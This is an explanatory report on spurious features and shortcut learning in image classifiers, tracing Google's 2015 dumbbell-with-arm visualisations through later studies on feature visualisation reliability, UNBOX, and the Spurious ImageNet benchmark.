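# Human-incongruent features in vision models: the dumbbell's arm and other cues that people would ignore

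## How an image classifier learns which features to use

In 2015, engineers at Google had an image-recognition network generate pictures of dumbbells, and the pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. A person asked to draw a dumbbell draws a bar with a weight at each end, without an arm.

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. It can raise its score for a category because of something people would not count as evidence for it, such as an arm, a patch of snow or a marker on an X-ray. This report calls such a property a "human-incongruent feature", which is not an established technical term. Researchers mostly use "spurious feature" or "shortcut", which have more exact meanings. The bar and weights of a dumbbell are core features, meaning properties of the object itself. The arm is an incidental cue, meaning something that often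 appears with the object in photographs but is not part of it.

### From pixels to a class score

A digital colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from weighted combinations of the old ones. By the last layer but one, the photograph has become a single list of numbers. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), worked with a network in which that list has 2,048 entries. If $\phi_j(x)$ stands for the $j$-th entry for photograph $x$, the final layer computes a class score, or logit, for each class $k$:

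$$z_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_{kj}$ is a weight learned in training, and $b_k$ is a constant for class $k$. An entry with a large value and a positive weight raises the score, no matter what in the picture made it large. If some entry responds to forearms and has a positive weight for "dumbbell", a forearm in the picture raises the dumbbell score.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), a paper on a small ten-class benchmark, gives the usual form:

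$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Because the scores are exponentiated, adding 1 to the dumbbell score multiplies the ratio of the dumbbell's probability to any other class's by about 2.7. When the top scores are close, a modest contribution from an incidental cue can determine which class the model picks.

The network's weights come from training, which MIT's *Introduction to Learning* describes as a search for the function with the lowest average error over a set of labelled photographs. For classifiers, the error on one photograph is usually the cross-entropy loss, which reduces to $-\log p$, where $p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In the textbook's example, the network gives the correct label for a photograph of a guitarfish a probability of about 40 percent, so the loss is $-\log 0.4$, or about 0.92. If the probability were 80 percent, the loss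 would be about 0.22.

After each batch of photographs, an algorithm changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For the final layer, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w_{kj}$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,\phi_j(x)$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. On a photograph labelled "dumbbell", a training step therefore raises the dumbbell weight of every entry with a positive value, in proportion to that value. The training signal doesn't indicate which part of the picture the label refers to, so the same rule applies to an entry that responds to the bar and an entry that responds to the forearm. Over many photographs the steps partly cancel, and which entries end up with large weights depends on the whole training set and on the network.

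### One label for the whole picture

Much of the research on incidental cues uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the internet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition that made part of ImageNet the standard benchmark for object recognition. From 2012 to 2014, the competition's training set held 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes, including "dumbbell". The organisers used image search engines to look up each class's name and synonyms in several languages, and paid online workers to check that each picture contained the object. They encouraged the workers to accept pictures regardless of clutter or the number of objects in view.

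Each photograph has one label. A picture of an athlete lifting weights in front of a mirror may be labelled only "dumbbell". That label is correct, and wrong labels are rare. The organisers checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found five errors. But even a correct label doesn't show which part of the picture is the object. Russakovsky and colleagues found that in the average class, the object takes up 35.8 percent of the picture's area, so much of what the network receives under the object's name is something else.

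The organisers knew about this, and in 2011 they added a second task, in which an algorithm also had to draw a box around the object, to find out whether algorithms learned the look of the object "rather than its image context". For that task they had workers draw boxes on roughly 40 percent of the training photographs. But the main classification task included no locations, so a network trained for it in the usual way receives only the picture and the label.

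### Accuracy on similar pictures and on different ones

Researchers test a classifier on pictures held out of training to find out whether it has learned anything beyond the training photographs themselves. For the ImageNet competition, the organisers gathered additional pictures with the same search strategy and divided them at random into a validation set and a test set. A high score on such pictures rules out mere memorisation, but it is weak evidence about which features the network uses. If a search for "dumbbell" mostly returns photographs of somebody lifting one, the test set will mostly show that too, and relying on the arm will lower the network's score very little.

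This kind of testing assumes that the training and test pictures come from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same mix of content (Beery, 2024, *Out-of-distribution generalization*, lecture at MIT). In use they seldom do, because the weather, the city or the measuring instrument changes. Such a change is called a distribution shift, and accuracy under it is a separate quantity from accuracy on held-out pictures of the same kind. Liu, Tang and Qin (2025) call distribution shift "inherently linked to AI safety" and, for that reason, a central research challenge. A shift does harm when it breaks the link between a cue and an object, for instance when a classifier trained on photographs from gyms has to classify photographs from a shop, where the dumbbells sit on shelves.

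### Correlated, spurious and harmful

Neuhaus and colleagues admit that spurious features are hard to define properly, but they give a workable definition in three stages, using sets. Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, and let $S$ be the set of all images that contain some feature $s$. In their running example, the class is hummingbirds and the feature is bird feeders.

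- The feature is *correlated* with the class if the two often appear together although neither guarantees the other. Formally, $C_k \setminus S$ (hummingbirds without feeders) and $S \setminus C_k$ (feeders without hummingbirds) both have members.
- A correlated feature becomes *spurious* when the classifier picks it up as a feature of the class, so that a feeder raises the score for "hummingbird".
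- A spurious feature is *harmful* when it is enough on its own to trigger the class, with the object absent.

The formal condition in the first stage is very weak. Nearly any object and feature would meet it, even hummingbirds and staircases, so the requirement that the two often appear together rules out most pairs. A modest overlap can be enough. In ImageNet, 15 percent of the hummingbird training photographs show a feeder and another 15 percent show part of one. The other 70 percent show no feeder, yet classifiers learned to associate feeders with hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues show ten photographs from the web with a feeder and no hummingbird, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled every one "hummingbird", with reported confidence from 78 to 94 percent. The researchers chose these photographs to show the effect, so the examples establish that a feeder can trigger the label but not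 how often it does.

The second stage varies in degree and is not necessarily a fault. People also become more confident that a blurred shape is a hummingbird when it hovers at a feeder, according to the same paper. People and classifiers differ at the third stage, because people do not mistake an empty feeder for a bird.

A shared feature can also cause harm by leading a classifier to confuse two classes. Fireboats and fountains both have jets of water. Because ImageNet has more training photographs with a jet under "fireboat" than under "fountain", a classifier may call a fountain a fireboat. Similarly, the feeder leads classifiers to label some photographs of bees sitting on it "hummingbird", even though "bee" is one of the classes and the bee is in plain view.

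### Four kinds of test picture

The two sets divide all possible test pictures into four kinds. The table shows the answer to "hummingbird?" for each kind under four simple rules that a classifier might follow.

| Test picture | Set | The bird decides | The feeder decides | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | $C_k \cap S$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
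| Hummingbird, no feeder | $C_k \setminus S$ | yes | no | yes | no |
| Feeder, no hummingbird | $S \setminus C_k$ | no | yes | yes | no |
| Neither | outside both | no | no | no | no |

All four rules give the same answers in the first and last rows, so only pictures from the middle rows can distinguish them, however many of the others a test contains. The removal test shows the object without the cue, and a "no" means that recognition depends on the cue. The cue-only test shows the cue without the object, and a "yes" means that the cue is enough by itself, which is what makes a spurious feature harmful. Both tests are needed to identify the rule, because a classifier can pass one and fail the other. If either the bird or the feeder is enough, the classifier recognises every hummingbird but also reports hummingbirds at empty feeders. If it needs both, it never mistakes an empty feeder for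 a hummingbird, but it misses hummingbirds in the woods.

The ordinary ImageNet test set is poorly suited to detecting the "either is enough" rule. In the training photographs, the hummingbird feeder appears only under the label "hummingbird". The organisers gathered the test photographs in the same way, so the third row of the table is probably close to empty there too. Neuhaus and colleagues say that this kind of spurious feature need not hurt test performance but can still cause unexpected behaviour once the classifier is in use.

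Actual classifiers add up scores instead of following yes-or-no rules, but adding scores can produce all four rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strongest rival class always scores 4, and that "hummingbird" wins if its score is higher. If the bird contributes 6 and the feeder 5, either is enough. If each contributes 3, both are needed. If the bird contributes 1 and the feeder 6, the feeder alone determines the result. If the bird contributes 6 and the feeder 1, the bird alone determines the result, although the feeder still adds to the score. The feeder is then spurious by the definition above, yet the classifier passes both tests if the tester looks only at the winning class. It therefore helps to record changes in the score as well as changes in the answer.

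Both tests are harder to interpret in practice than the table suggests. Photographs of hummingbirds away from feeders may differ in other ways too (the bird may be smaller or more blurred), so the missing feeder may not be the cause of a drop in accuracy. An experimenter can instead erase the feeder from a photograph and keep the same bird, but editing leaves marks that the network may respond to. Because real and edited photographs have different weaknesses, a result that holds with both is stronger evidence than a result with only one.

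### Shortcuts, and the rats in the maze

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, so the word applies to the rule and not to the feature it uses. As a small example, the researchers trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their location instead of their appearance.

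At least three rules would have correctly classified the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The training data did not favour any of them. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people tend to have clear expectations about it, and here most would go by shape. The example is artificial, and they note that the design of a convolutional network, the usual type for images at the time, would have prevented it from using position as a shortcut. Designers can rule out some shortcuts in this way, but they have to anticipate them.

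Neuhaus and colleagues use "shortcut" a little more narrowly, for the worst case, in which the network has linked only the spurious feature to the class. By their definition, the hummingbird classifier has a harmful spurious feature but no shortcut, because it also recognises the bird. Its rule is still a shortcut under the broader definition, since it works on the usual test pictures and fails on empty feeders. The broader definition is more useful here because it covers both kinds of failure in the table.

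Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that found their way through a complex maze by smelling the different paints on its walls. The rats had appeared to use subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have at best crude colour vision. When the experimenters controlled for smell but kept the colours, the rats lost the ability. This follows the logic of a removal test, although the story is a good anecdote rather than a published experiment. It comes from a personal communication in the early 1990s, which its source confirmed by email in 2019.

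*Shortcuts*, a popular version of the argument that three of the same researchers wrote for The Gradient, calls the mistake that the experimenters nearly made the "same strategy assumption". People make this assumption when they see an animal or a machine do as well as a person and conclude that it does so in the same way. The essay notes that a network can often identify the object in an ImageNet photograph by its background or its texture, so people who see the network's accuracy may wrongly assume that it recognizes objects as they do.

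## The dumbbell that came with an arm: Google's images of 2015

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published the dumbbell pictures in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, on 18 June 2015. They wrote that people train a network on many examples and hope it will learn what matters about an object and ignore the rest. A fork, for example, needs a handle and two to four tines, but it can be any colour or size. Accuracy figures don't show whether a network has learned this, so they checked by having networks generate pictures of particular classes.

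Mordvintsev and his co-authors chose most of their examples to show that the method works, but they included the dumbbells to show that it can expose a mistake. The pictures did contain dumbbells, but "it seems no picture of a dumbbell is complete without a muscular weightlifter". Popular Science's *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence’s Dreams Look Like* described the same shapes less generously, as "long, stringy arm-things". Mordvintsev and his co-authors concluded that the network had not fully captured the essence of a dumbbell and suggested a reason: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it."

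The engineers did not follow up the "maybe". They identified the network only as one they had designed, did not say how many training pictures showed arms and how many did not, and reported no test of how well the network recognised either kind. Later accounts were less cautious. Less than three weeks after the post, Birkett (2015), in *What the dog-fish and camel-bird can tell us*, described the network's dumbbell as "requiring an arm" and compared this to believing that cherries are only found on top of ice cream sundaes. Whether the pictures support this reading depends on how the engineers made them.

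### Climbing the class score

The technique, class visualisation, reverses the roles of training. In training, the photographs stay fixed and an algorithm adjusts the weights. In class visualisation, the weights stay fixed and an algorithm adjusts the pixels:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. For every pixel, this number indicates whether making it brighter would raise or lower the "dumbbell" score, and how steeply.
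3. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score.
4. Hold the image to the statistics of ordinary photographs, for instance by requiring neighbouring pixels to have similar values, and return to step 2.

The formula goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If $z_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for image $x$, as before, they looked for the image that solves

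$$\max_x \; z_k(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$$

The second term penalizes the sum of the squared pixel values, weighted by $\lambda$, so that the search cannot raise the score simply by making pixels extreme. Each step replaces $x$ with $x + \eta\,(\nabla_x z_k(x) - 2\lambda x)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The search ends at a local optimum, an image that no small change improves, and another starting image may lead to a different optimum.

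Simonyan and his co-authors took the basic idea from a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues, who had used it on the hidden units of networks trained without labels. As far as Simonyan's group knew, they were the first to apply it to classifiers trained on ImageNet. They started from a blank image instead of noise. They noted that a single generated picture captures different aspects of a class's appearance, but did not discuss whether any of those aspects lay outside the object.

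They maximised the score and not the probability, and the choice affects what the dumbbell pictures can show. Differentiating the logarithm of the softmax probability gives

$$\nabla_x \log p_k = \nabla_x z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j$$

The sum includes the scores of all the other classes, so an algorithm that maximizes the probability can raise it by removing evidence for those classes, without adding any for the target class. Simonyan and colleagues tried this, and the pictures were less clear. Maximizing the score avoids the problem but ignores the other classes. An arm might raise the scores for "dumbbell" and "barbell" equally. It would still appear in the generated picture, although it would not help the network choose between the two.

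Step 4 is necessary because an unconstrained search produces an image full of noise and fine meaningless patterns to which the network still responds strongly, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization*, a later guide to these methods. Researchers have tried many constraints, including blurring the image at every step and shifting it at random so that only patterns that survive a small movement can build up. The most photorealistic results come from using a second model that has learned what photographs look like, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear what came from the classifier and what came from the second model.

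The arm very probably reflects something in the network. Google's engineers said they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated as they are in natural images, and that constraint contains nothing specific to dumbbells or weightlifters. A constraint learned from pictures of people exercising could have supplied the arm itself.

### Deep Dream, the better-known procedure

The same blog post introduced a second procedure, later called DeepDream, and people usually apply that name to the dumbbell pictures too. *Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 essay on machine-made images, captions them "DeepDream". The name appeared after the pictures, on 1 July 2015, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*, released code that let users supply their own image and choose which layers of the network to enhance.

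Deep Dream has no target class. TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a tutorial for programmers, begins with a photograph of a Labrador, passes it through the network, and changes the pixels so that the activations in a chosen layer increase. It then enlarges the picture and repeats the process, so that patterns appear at several scales. In the version of the objective that Olah and colleagues give, the quantity to maximise is the sum of the squared activations $a_i(x)$ in the layer, and its gradient is

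$$\nabla_x \sum_i a_i(x)^2 = 2 \sum_i a_i(x)\, \nabla_x a_i(x)$$

Each unit influences the pixels in proportion to its current activation, so any feature the layer already detects faintly becomes stronger at an increasing rate. A cloud that slightly resembles a bird turns into a detailed bird.

What appears in a Deep Dream image depends on the training data as well as the photograph. *Sensory Optimization* (2019), an essay on neural networks and art, attributes the many dogs in these images to ImageNet, which requires a network to tell apart 120 breeds. A network trained on pictures of places produces arches and windows instead. But a dog's face in a plate of meatballs is no evidence that the network uses meatballs to recognise dogs, because Deep Dream doesn't try to raise the score of any class. An arm in a Deep Dream image would be equally uninformative about dumbbells. The arm in the dumbbell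 pictures is more informative because the search that produced them was designed only to raise the score for "dumbbell".

### What an arm in the picture establishes

If the engineers had instead looked through a large collection of photographs for those with the highest dumbbell scores, most might have shown an arm even if the network ignored arms, because people photograph dumbbells in use. Generated pictures avoid this problem because the search adds a pattern only if the pattern, or something that comes with it, raises the score. For this reason, Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates the causes of a network's behaviour from things that merely correlate with the causes. By this reasoning, arm-like shapes raised the dumbbell score in Google's network, at least in pictures resembling the generated ones, which makes the arm a spurious feature in the terms of the previous section.

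This doesn't mean that the network needed the arm, or that an arm was enough. Suppose two networks each add up the contributions of a dumbbell and an arm, either of which can be present or absent, and the strongest rival class again always scores 4.

| Picture | Network A: dumbbell adds 6, arm adds 1 | Network B: dumbbell adds 1, arm adds 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell with arm | 7 | 7 |
| Dumbbell alone | 6 | 1 |
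| Arm alone | 1 | 6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Both networks give their highest score, 7, to a picture of a dumbbell with an arm. Yet network A recognises every dumbbell and never mistakes an arm for one, while network B misses dumbbells on a shelf and detects one whenever somebody bares an arm. Class visualisation produces the picture in the first row, but the two networks differ only in the second and third rows. With Simonyan and colleagues' penalty, the arm would at least come out fainter for network A than for network B. But in a real network the score is a highly non-linear function of the pixels, so the arm's prominence doesn't show how much it contributes to the score.

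Birkett's phrase "requiring an arm" describes network B or a network that needs both cues, but the blog post fits network A just as well. Telling these networks apart requires both the removal test and the cue-only test, which other researchers later ran with real photographs of the ImageNet class.

The suggested cause is also stronger than necessary. Classifiers learned to use feeders to recognize hummingbirds even though most of the hummingbird photographs lacked one. Google's network may well have been trained on many pictures of dumbbells alone and still relied partly on arms.

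The absence of lone dumbbells may also be a result of the method. Olah and colleagues point out that optimisation generally gives only one extremely positive example, which may show only one "facet" of what the network responds to. A network trained on dogs should recognise both close-ups of faces and whole animals in profile, but a single generated picture might contain only faces. Similarly, a network that recognises dumbbells both in the hand and on the floor could produce only pictures of dumbbells in the hand, if those score slightly higher.

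### How far generated images can be trusted

Two later studies tested whether people can use such images to predict what a network will do, and a third compared how a network processes generated images and real photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied Inception V1, a Google network trained on ImageNet. They tested feature maps (groups of hidden units that respond to the same pattern at different places in a picture) rather than class scores. Participants saw some reference images that activated a feature map strongly and some that activated it very little, then picked which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

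In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time when the reference images were generated and 92 percent of the time when they were real photographs from ImageNet, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster on average with the photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same ranking. In one condition, participants saw a single reference image, which is closer to how a reader sees the dumbbell, and accuracy fell to about 65 percent with a generated image and 73 percent with a photograph. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

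Borowski and colleagues chose photographs from the two extremes of activation, which made the task about as easy as it could be, so 82 percent is closer to an upper bound than to a typical value. Real photographs may also have had an advantage because the test pictures were photographs too. The researchers reply that the test should use photographs because people want to know how a network treats them. The generated images still helped, since participants did little better than chance without any reference images.

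Recognising what activates a feature map is different from knowing which part of a picture causes the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could identify that part in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more. For a dumbbell, this would be like asking whether covering the arm or the weights reduces the activation more.

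The study had 323 online participants and more than 12,000 trials. People who saw no reference images were right 60 percent of the time, presumably because they could guess that the unit responded to something prominent. Generated images raised this to 67 percent, but real photographs, blurred photographs and a mixture of real and generated images all gave 66 or 67 percent. Someone who always chose the copy in which the main object stays visible would be right 63 percent of the time without any reference images. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only slightly higher than the online participants.

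This is weak support for the claim that generated images isolate causes. They may do so in principle, but people who looked at them predicted the effect of an intervention no better than people who looked at ordinary photographs, which contain misleading correlations. Zimmermann and colleagues note that square patches of one size cannot cover a feature precisely, which limits how well anyone could do. Participants also had to guess what hidden units meant, whereas a reader of Google's post knows that the picture is supposed to show a dumbbell and can see that the arm is extra.

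In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) came closer to the dumbbell case by studying images generated for the final layer of Inception V1, where each unit stands for a class. They reasoned that if a generated cat explains how the network processes real cats, the two should activate similar units throughout the network. For each layer, they measured the correlation between the activations from generated and real images of the same class, scaled so that 1 meant as similar as two real photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes.

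Through the first two thirds of the network, the value was close to 0, meaning that a generated cat resembled real cats about as little as a real cat resembles a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some of the early mismatch is harmless, since a picture can have strange colours and textures and still contain a recognisable arm. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, because units there respond to parts of objects. A generated arm and a photographed arm could therefore affect the dumbbell score by different routes, and the photographed arm could contribute much less.

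Networks A and B above are a small instance of a mathematical argument in the same paper. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for a general neural network, knowing the images with the highest and lowest scores, and the scores themselves, is not enough to guarantee a useful prediction for any other image. For any method of predicting from these extremes, there is a network with the same extremes on which the worst error is at least half the distance between the highest and lowest scores. No method can therefore guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint. The extremes don't even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image will score nearer the top or the bottom. This is true even for a function that just adds up weighted inputs, if it has more than one input.

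Visualisations can be right most of the time without a guarantee, and the 82 percent in the first experiment suggests that real networks are less misleading than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce arbitrary visualisations while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same. They recommend using such images to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other methods. Mordvintsev and colleagues' "maybe" is consistent with that advice, since they drew a good hypothesis about arms from the picture and did not treat it as confirmed.

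### A search that needs only the output probabilities

Class visualisation needs the network's weights to compute the gradient, but companies often offer a classifier only as an online service that accepts a picture and returns probabilities. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to such services by searching through text descriptions instead of pixels.

The search starts from the prompt "a picture of a random object". An image generator turns the prompt into a picture, and the classifier returns its probability for the target class. The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones to see whether the last change helped, and with a fixed threshold to decide how large the next change should be. One language model then critiques the prompt, and another rewrites it. The cycle stops when the classifier has chosen the target class for ten pictures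 in a row, or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full run takes a little over four hours for one class.

UNBOX has to maximize the class probability, which Simonyan and colleagues advised against. The risk is smaller here because the image generator produces only realistic pictures, so the search cannot end in noise.

The method also includes a step that Google's engineers did not have. Whenever a prompt does well, the program generates a picture from each of the prompt's meaningful words alone and records the probability of the target class. If the word names an incidental cue, this roughly tests how the model responds to the cue by itself. Carnemolla and colleagues found that water, waves and sea animals often triggered the class "snorkel" in a ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. General scenes of typing activated "space bar" in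 a vision transformer, a newer type of network, whether or not the key was visible. These are selected examples, and the researchers did not report how often such pictures made the target class the model's top prediction. By default, a prompt counts as successful once the probability passes 1 percent, so a word on the final list may not be enough to make the model choose that class.

On 30 ImageNet classes, half of them chosen for known spurious features, Carnemolla and colleagues compared the five best words for each class with the class's name. On a scale where random words scored 0.03, UNBOX scored 0.64 for the ResNet50 and 0.49 for the transformer. CLIPDissect, a method that uses both the network's weights and a set of photographs, scored 0.77 and 0.27. They acknowledge that a low score is ambiguous, because a correct description of a classifier that relies on typing scenes would not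 resemble the words "space bar". They also compared the words with automatic captions of 100 training photographs per class, and UNBOX's scores were nearly the same, 0.63 and 0.45. The 2015 post didn't check whether a generated cue matches what the training pictures contain. The caption comparison partly does, but an average similarity doesn't separate words for the object from words for its surroundings.

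The search can only find features that can be described in words. It failed on "howler monkey", where many training photographs have a background of dense foliage whose fine texture is hard to describe. The image generator also introduces its own correlations. Given only the word "dumbbell", it may draw a hand around the bar, and given "gym", it may add a rack of weights. If the classifier then gave either picture a high probability, it would be unclear which part of the picture it had used.

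## Athletes without dumbbells: testing the cue with real photographs

Using real photographs rules out the possibility that an image generator added the hand. Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, a collection of photographs for 100 ImageNet classes. Each photograph shows a cue that often accompanies an object, but not the object itself. For the class "dumbbell", the cue is "athlete", and the collection contains 75 photographs of athletes with no dumbbell in view. For each of these photographs, at least two of four ImageNet classifiers predicted "dumbbell".

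This cue-only test, which Google's engineers did not run in 2015, shows that an athlete can be enough to trigger the class. The athlete is therefore a harmful spurious feature for the classifiers that gave this answer. The test doesn't show what Google's network did, since that network was not among the four. "Athlete" is also a broader cue than "arm", because photographs of athletes also tend to show bare skin, sports clothes, a typical posture and often a gym, any of which may have raised the score. Neuhaus and colleagues call their labels coarse and note that many overlap.

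### Splitting the score into contributions

Neuhaus and colleagues wanted to search all 1,000 classes without guessing the cues in advance, so they started from the classifier's last layer. That layer computes the score for class $k$ by adding up the products $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$. The researchers kept the products separate, as a list $\psi_k(x)$.

They computed the list for every training photograph of a class and took the average, $\bar\psi_k$. Then they used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, to find the directions in which the lists vary most around that average. A direction here is a fixed pattern of entries that rise and fall together. If some dumbbell photographs show an athlete and others show only the weights, one direction may separate the two groups. The directions $v_1, \dots, v_D$ are at right angles to each other and have length 1, so a photograph's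 difference from the average is exactly the sum of its parts along them. The class score then becomes

$$z_k(x) = c_k + \sum_{l=1}^{D} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x), \qquad \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = s_l\,d_l(x)$$

The constant $c_k$ is the average score of the class's training photographs. The number $d_l(x)$ measures how far the photograph's list lies from the average list along direction $l$. The factor $s_l$, the sum of the entries of $v_l$, converts that distance into points of class score. A contribution of +4 means that whatever the direction stands for adds four points to the photograph's score, relative to the average training photograph. The formula is exact. The researchers call the method neural PCA.

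Someone has to look at pictures to work out what a direction stands for, because the mathematics alone can't show it. For each class, the researchers took the 128 directions with the most variation and generated a picture for each, starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to raise that direction's contribution to the class score. This resembles the technique behind the 2015 images, but it targets one part of the score instead of the whole. If the picture shows an athlete without a dumbbell and the network still gives "dumbbell" a high probability, the direction is a good candidate for a harmful spurious feature. The researchers kept the ten directions per class whose pictures received the highest probability.

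A machine-learning researcher then looked at each generated picture, together with the five training photographs in which the direction contributed most and heatmaps of where the contribution came from. A direction counted as spurious if it met three conditions:

- The generated picture mainly showed something other than the object.
- The five photographs consistently showed the same thing.
- The heatmaps lay mostly off the object.

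One class took about 45 seconds, and all 1,000 took about 13 hours. The first person marked 337 directions. A second person checked them and removed the doubtful ones, which left 322 spurious features in 230 classes. (Another version of the paper gives 233 classes.)

All of this work used an adversarially robust ResNet50, a network trained to give the same answer despite small, deliberate changes to the pixels. With an ordinary network, the generated pictures would have been meaningless noise. But the robust network is only 57.4 percent accurate on ImageNet, so a cue it uses might not matter to better classifiers. The researchers therefore needed photographs they could show to any classifier.

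### Seventy-five photographs for each class

The researchers took the photographs from OpenImages, a public collection of about 9 million. For each labelled direction, they sorted the collection by the direction's contribution and searched from the top. A photograph qualified if two people agreed that it showed the cue but not the object, and if at least two of four classifiers (the robust network and three ordinary ones) chose the class. They selected 100 of the 322 features, no more than one per class, and collected 75 photographs for each.

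To measure how much a classifier relies on the cue, they compared these photographs with ImageNet test photographs that do show the object. Each pair has one photograph with the object and one without, and their score, the AUC (area under the curve), is the share of pairs in which the photograph with the object gets the higher class probability. Suppose a classifier gives three photographs of dumbbells "dumbbell" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two photographs of athletes 0.6 and 0.2. The dumbbell photograph gets the higher probability in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With 50 test photographs and 75 of athletes, there are 3,750 pairs.

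A classifier that ignores the cue should score 1, which ought to be easy because none of the 75 photographs contains the object. A score of 0.5 means that the probability doesn't distinguish the two groups. The robust network scored only 0.279 on "flagpole", so in more than 70 percent of pairs it gave a higher "flagpole" probability to a picture of a flag without a pole than to a picture of a flagpole.

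The table gives the average AUC over all 100 classes for some of the networks that Neuhaus and colleagues tested. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes.

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.1% | 0.850 |
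| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1,000 classes | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1,000 classes | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-L | 2 billion captioned pictures, then 1,000 classes | 88.2% | 0.912 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k only | not measured | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | not measured | 0.943 |

More accurate networks generally do better, but the training data also seems to matter. VOLO-D5 and the second ConvNeXt-L have almost the same accuracy, but the one first trained on ImageNet-21k has the higher AUC. This is likely because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A network trained on it has to tell a flag from a flagpole, whereas a network trained on 1,000 classes can treat the flag as evidence of a flagpole. Some of the advantage disappears when the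 network is retrained on 1,000 classes. Training on captioned pictures gives the same improvement as training on ImageNet-21k. Researchers have since tested multimodal language models on the same 100 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features are mainly a problem with the training set rather than the classifier, because so many different networks share the weakness. The comparison between training sets supports this, although the filter had already favoured photographs that fool several networks at once.

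### Pucks, quills and the limits of the score

Networks can have an average AUC above 0.9 and still do badly on some classes. Even after training on ImageNet-21k, they had trouble with "bakery", "flagpole", "wing" and "pole", where the AUC can be as low as 0.5.

The 75 photographs for "puck" show ice hockey players and no puck, yet the classifier labelled all of them "puck", with an AUC of 0.69. In the training photographs the puck is tiny or out of view, while the players and the edge of the rink fill the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned the puck, which makes this a shortcut even in their narrow sense.

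A high AUC doesn't guarantee correct classifications either, because it measures how a class's probabilities rank across images and ignores which class has the highest probability in each image. If the three dumbbells in the example had scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the two athletes 0.6 and 0.55, the AUC would be 1. But the classifier would call both athletes dumbbells, because no other class can have a higher probability when one is above 0.5. Something similar happened with "quill", for which the cue is handwritten text. A ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached an AUC of 0.93, yet it chose "quill" for most of the pages without a quill (71 percent according to the paper's text, 76 percent according to a caption).

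These percentages don't estimate how often a classifier would make the mistake in use, because the researchers searched among the photographs where the cue contributed most and kept only those that at least two of the four classifiers got wrong. A classifier that mistakes 75 athletes in the dataset for dumbbells may still be right about nearly all athletes elsewhere. The collection is better suited to comparing classifiers, though the four used to filter the photographs are at a disadvantage because the filter selected for their mistakes.

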